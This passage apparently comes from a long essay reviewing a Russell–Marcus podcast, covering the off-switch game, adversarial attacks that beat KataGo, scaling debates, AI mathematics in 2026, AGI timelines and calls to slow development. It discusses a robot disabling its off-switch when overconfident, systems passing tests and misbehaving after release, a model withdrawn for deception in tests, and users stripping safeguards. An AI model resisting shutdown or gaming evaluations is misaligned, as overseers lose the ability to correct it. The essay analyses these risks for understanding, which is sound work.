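The 30% threshold is the robot's own chance of being wrong about the action, so in this example it defers only while it estimates that the person is less likely to be wrong. This becomes a problem as the robot learns and grows more certain. Once it is 99% sure that an action is good, it has no reason to consult anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. Little is lost if the robot has learned correctly, but if it is confidently mistaken, it will bypass people when they most need to stop it.

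Later work has made this objection more precise but hasn't answered it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is not fully rational, the robot will disable the switch unless it is uncertain. But as the figures above show, uncertainty isn't always enough. Designers can't just add more doubt, either. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the balance they would have to strike, since a robot with too much doubt keeps asking for permission and is too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra doubt reduces a robot's usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from, which is a problem for a general-purpose machine.

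They also pointed out that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. The game also assumes that the robot already aims to serve the person, which is probably a bigger gap. Giving a real system that aim is most of the problem, and the theorem doesn't help with it.

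### Reliability and control

According to Summify, the guests discussed probabilistic programming as one possible route to more reliable and transparent AI. In this approach, programmers write out a model of the world with explicit probabilities. Russell's reply to Marcus, that a reliable and very capable system would still need controlling, also applies to systems built this way.

That reply is right about reliability in the ordinary sense, which is how well a machine reaches its objective, whether or not the objective is good. Marcus could define reliability more broadly, as doing what people mean, including the parts they forgot to mention, but building a system that is reliable in that sense would still require solving Russell's problem.

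Interpretability, which Marcus also wanted, helps Russell's plan more than Russell suggested in his reply. The robot in the off-switch game defers only if the person judges well enough, and nobody can judge a plan they can't understand. If people could see what a system planned to do and why, they would make fewer mistakes, and deferring to them would make sense even for a fairly confident machine. A robot that is 90% sure of its plan will still defer to someone who is wrong 5% of the time. This may not carry over to machines far more capable than their overseers. A chess player, for example, can follow every move a computer makes and still not see why it is winning.

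Progress on Marcus's problem could also make Russell's more urgent. A system that often fails at long tasks would probably fail at a harmful plan too, and that protection disappears as AI becomes more reliable.

Marcus's proposal for review before release has a related weakness, because it relies on systems behaving the same way in tests as they will afterwards. A system that works out how it is scored can pass without being safe. Tests can expose an unreliable chatbot because it makes mistakes during them, but a capable system with the wrong goal might make no mistakes until after its release.

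## Where they disagreed: deep learning, timelines and slowing down

Russell and Marcus both doubted that larger networks trained on more data would be enough to produce AGI. A few listeners who discussed the episode online recalled that Marcus treated this as obvious and Russell pushed back. They also recalled that Russell seemed more open to the possibility that current methods would suffice, and that some of ChatGPT's answers had moved him in that direction.

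The claim in dispute, often called the scaling hypothesis, is that the methods of early 2023 needed only more data and computing power to reach AGI. It could be false even if an AGI ends up relying mostly on neural networks.

### The ring of stones

Some of the best evidence against scaling came from the board game Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In 2022 KataGo was the strongest Go program the public could download, and it played far better than any human professional.

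In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues, including Russell, looked for weaknesses in the Go program KataGo. They trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could get the output of KataGo's network for any position, but had no access to the network's internals. It learned only from its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than to play Go well.

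The attacker first found a simple trick, which was to get KataGo to pass too early and so end the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker, which found a deeper flaw. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then captured the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring.

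KataGo looks ahead before each move, and examining about 4,000 positions per move was enough to make it stronger than the best human players. Although the attacker lost to human amateurs, it beat that version of KataGo in 97% of 1,000 games. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

People could learn the trick too. According to PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI*, Kellin Pelrine, a strong American amateur who worked on the study, learned it from the attacker's game records and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. He also beat a top-ranked KataGo bot after giving it nine free stones, a head start that would almost never let a professional lose. The *Financial Times* reported his wins in February 2023, less than three weeks before the podcast. Its article, which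 JL (2023) reposted in *Rumors of humanity's irrelevance may be premature*, described the wins as a sign of a fundamental flaw in deep learning. Russell told the newspaper that people had been far too hasty in crediting machines with superhuman intelligence.

The flaw was hard to fix. From December 2022 KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from ring positions, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against the repaired program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that even after well over a year of this training, the May 2024 version of KataGo could be beaten by another attacker more than half the time.

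They also tried a more thorough repair. In each of nine rounds, they trained an attacker and then trained KataGo to resist it. The final version beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, won 81% of its games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. Replacing KataGo's type of network with a transformer, the general design behind language models, didn't remove the weakness either.

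A human beginner learns that connected stones live or die together, whatever shape they make. KataGo seems to have learned something that works for ordinary shapes but fails for rings. So a program can be superhuman on average without having learned a concept that amateurs find easy, which supports both guests' doubts.

The flaw in KataGo is weaker evidence about deep learning as a whole. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play, in which KataGo learns by playing against itself, caused the flaw. If a program practises only against an opponent with the same blind spot, the games may never expose it. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, so they may not share this particular weakness, although they have others.

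### Circuits and long multiplication

According to Summify's summary of Making Sense, the speakers also discussed a more general argument that neural networks are a clumsy way to represent rules. A trained network is a fixed circuit with a set number of layers.

A programmer can write the rule for long multiplication in a few lines that work for numbers of any length, because the program can repeat the steps until the digits run out. A fixed circuit can't repeat steps indefinitely, so it needs more parts for longer numbers, and training has to set those parts correctly from examples. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, far too many to expect a network to learn the answers from ordinary text. Even a circuit that multiplied every pair correctly would have no parts to handle a fifth digit.

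Marcus had run a simpler experiment on the same problem in the 1990s, which he describes in World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI “Reasoning”*. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers that all ended in the same digit. The networks copied most new numbers with that ending correctly, but failed when the final digit changed. A person would have seen that the rule was to repeat the input. Marcus concluded that networks generalise well near their training examples and badly beyond them, and he says this is still true.

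The circuit argument doesn't fully cover chatbots. Each run of the network is a fixed circuit, but a chatbot runs the network again for each new piece of text, so it can write out the intermediate steps of a multiplication. It can also write a short program and have a computer run it. The argument explains well why a model might fail to multiply in one go, but it doesn't show that a system built around the model will fail.

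### Mathematics in 2026

Systems built on language models have since become good at mathematics, contrary to what a listener might have concluded from these arguments. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard set of problems from the research group Epoch AI, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The best score when that tier came out in July 2025 was about 5%.

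The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", with speeds becoming infinite. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that blowup can happen, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). The proof came with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (De Domenico, *No, AI hasn’t officially solved Navier–Stokes. Yet*, 2026).

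The proof assumes that a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett calls OpenAI's route to the prize a controversial loophole. That objection became much weaker in November, when Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of blowup without any outside force. Credit is also disputed. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Alpöge, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents' proof is less original than it looked, though it is still extraordinary mathematics for a machine.

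These results overturn low estimates, including Marcus's, of what systems built on language models can do. In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, from around December 2024, he listed mathematical reasoning among the weaknesses of language models that nobody had come close to solving robustly. He has conceded a smaller miss, writing that his essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" had not anticipated how well Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for writing researched reports, might work.

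Marcus's reply, given to the World Science Festival in 2026, is that most recent progress has come from the "harness", the ordinary software around a language model, such as loops, conditional rules and programs that run code. He counts all of this as symbolic AI, the approach he had wanted to combine with neural networks since *The Algebraic Mind*. On this view, the successes of 2026 show that scaling wasn't enough, because companies had to add the missing symbolic parts.

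Marcus is right about the literal claim. OpenAI did not get its proof just by making the 2023 version of ChatGPT bigger and prompting it. But loops and proof checkers had existed for decades, and nobody had solved Navier–Stokes with them. The language model was the new part. Companies have also improved the models by training them to reason through trial and error, which is still deep learning. The hybrid that worked was much closer to the industry's approach than Marcus's criticisms had led people to expect.

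It is less clear how far success in mathematics carries over to other work. Kruer (2026) argues in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes* that a formal proof is the best possible case for AI agents. Mathematicians had spent decades checking that the problem was stated exactly as they meant it, and Lean could reject any invalid proof. Most jobs have neither advantage. Someone who asks for a better hospital rota can't state every requirement in advance, and no program can certify that the finished rota is good.

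Writing such requirements can take more effort than doing the work. Kruer gives the example of processor design, where a typical project reportedly has about three times as many specification and testing engineers as designers. Kruer also notes that software firms still hire weak engineers who would score far below the AI models they supervise, which would be odd if the models could do the whole job.

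FrontierMath partly addresses this. Its problems have definite answers, but a checker marks the model's answer only after the model has committed to it, so the checker can't guide it to the solution. The score therefore reflects real skill at finding answers. It is still little evidence of how well a model does tasks where people disagree over what a good answer is, or learn only months later whether an answer was good.

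Mathematicians also want more from a proof than correctness. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), they believed the 166-page proof but had learned very little from it. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. This matters for Marcus's hope that people could follow what advanced AI was doing, though it doesn't count against the system's ability.

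### When they expect AGI

Before the podcast, both men expected AGI later than many people in the industry did. In *Human Compatible*, Russell suggested a timeline of about eighty years and said this was more conservative than the typical AI researcher's. In 2022 Marcus offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2029. In a spring 2023 essay, *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together*, Marcus wrote that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, probably thought AGI was closer than Marcus himself did.

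Russell has since shortened his forecast. In *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*, a December 2025 interview on The Diary Of CEO, he called AGI in the coming decades virtually certain unless something like a nuclear war intervened or people chose not to build it. When the interviewer read out predictions from the heads of AI companies, most of which put AGI within about five years, Russell said he thought it would take longer.

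Russell's reason was close to Marcus's. He thought the world already had perhaps a thousand times more computing power than AGI needs, but lacked an understanding of how to build it properly. Companies had seized on language models and kept making them bigger. On this evidence, Russell was at least as doubtful about scaling in late 2025 as in 2023, though he was speaking before the mathematical results of 2026.

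His more recent warnings are about danger rather than the arrival of AGI. In November 2026 he said that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, could within a year become a threat comparable to giving weapons to billions of people, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). He was thinking of users who remove a model's safeguards and use it to make biological weapons, which a system well short of AGI could help them do.

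Marcus has changed less. In his December 2024 essay he said AGI would come, "just not soon", and that it would need new ideas, with language models as one tool among several. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) seriously doubted Musk's forecast that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. He had offered to bet Musk a million dollars on it. In December 2026 he told a conference in Dubai that AGI would not arrive in 2027, because current systems lack reliability and deep understanding (Anadolu Ajansı, *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*).

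In the September essay Marcus also said machines had met "approximately zero" of the ten challenges for AI that he set in late 2024. One was to turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof, with the Lean version, six days after the essay. That makes "approximately zero" look too harsh for that item, though a single new proof doesn't show that a machine can do the same for any proof in the literature.

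In November 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg's term means, roughly, a system that can do the thinking tasks a typical person can. Some of Marcus's ten challenges could be met only by exceptional people, and his September essay mentions novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. A machine could satisfy Legg's definition and fail most of Marcus's tests, so part of their disagreement is about what AGI means.

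The rest is about reliability. Marcus's first example of what machines still can't do is avoid making things up, which most people manage most of the time. If hallucinations persist through 2027, he will probably say AGI hasn't arrived, whatever else the systems can do.

### Slowing down

On 22 March 2023, two weeks after the podcast, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Russell and Marcus both signed it but had different worries.

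Marcus had reservations about the letter's details. That spring, he said he wanted to slow down so that researchers could work on making AI trustworthy and reliable, which had also been the theme of *Rebooting AI*. In *The Economist*, he and a co-author called for a neutral international agency to look for technical and political solutions.

Russell gave his reasons in the *Observer* in April. He had asked a Microsoft researcher who had studied GPT-4 whether it had developed goals of its own, and the researcher said he had no idea. Russell thought it reasonable to call releasing such a system worldwide irresponsible. A more reliable GPT-4 would have answered Marcus's main objection but not Russell's.

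The difference became public in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Russell and the heads of several leading AI companies signed it, but Marcus did not. According to the Taipei Times, he told an interviewer that he wasn't very concerned about extinction for now because the scenarios were "not that concrete".

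Marcus could imagine something nearly as bad: someone might use AI to cause chaos in the markets, the United States might wrongly blame Russia, and the quarrel might escalate into nuclear war. A convincing deception and a government that acted on it would be enough, even without superhuman AI. Marcus also worried that people were building systems they couldn't control very well, so he and Russell were closer in their views than their signatures suggest.

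Marcus asked why the company leaders who signed were working on AI at all if they really believed in the risk. Russell said on The Diary Of A CEO that those he had spoken to felt trapped in a race, because investors would replace any chief executive who dropped out. One had told him that the best case was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, since nothing less would make governments regulate. Their account suggests that a voluntary pause was never likely to last.

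Marcus doubts scaling but still thinks preparation is urgent. In his reply to Newton, he wrote that he would bet a lot on diminishing returns from language models, but not the entire species. He argued that even a 5% chance he was wrong was reason enough to start preparing at once, because a global treaty tends to take a decade. Someone can therefore accept his forecast and still support much of what Russell wants, since preparing too early would do far less harm than preparing too late.

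Russell has asked for more since 2023. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligent AI. Two months later, when the same interviewer asked whether he would press a button to stop all progress in AI, he said "Not yet", because he thought there was still a decent chance of guaranteeing safety. When OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 because it had been deceptive in tests, he said it was "about time", according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*.

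Open-weight models make slowing down harder because a pause on new training doesn't affect copies people already have. According to Daily Baltic, Russell suggested that manufacturers permanently build a security lock into computer chips as a safeguard. The lock would have to work on chips that governments can still influence, and it would come too late for those already sold.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that would let the US government block risky training. It would also require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, and Congress has not passed any such law.
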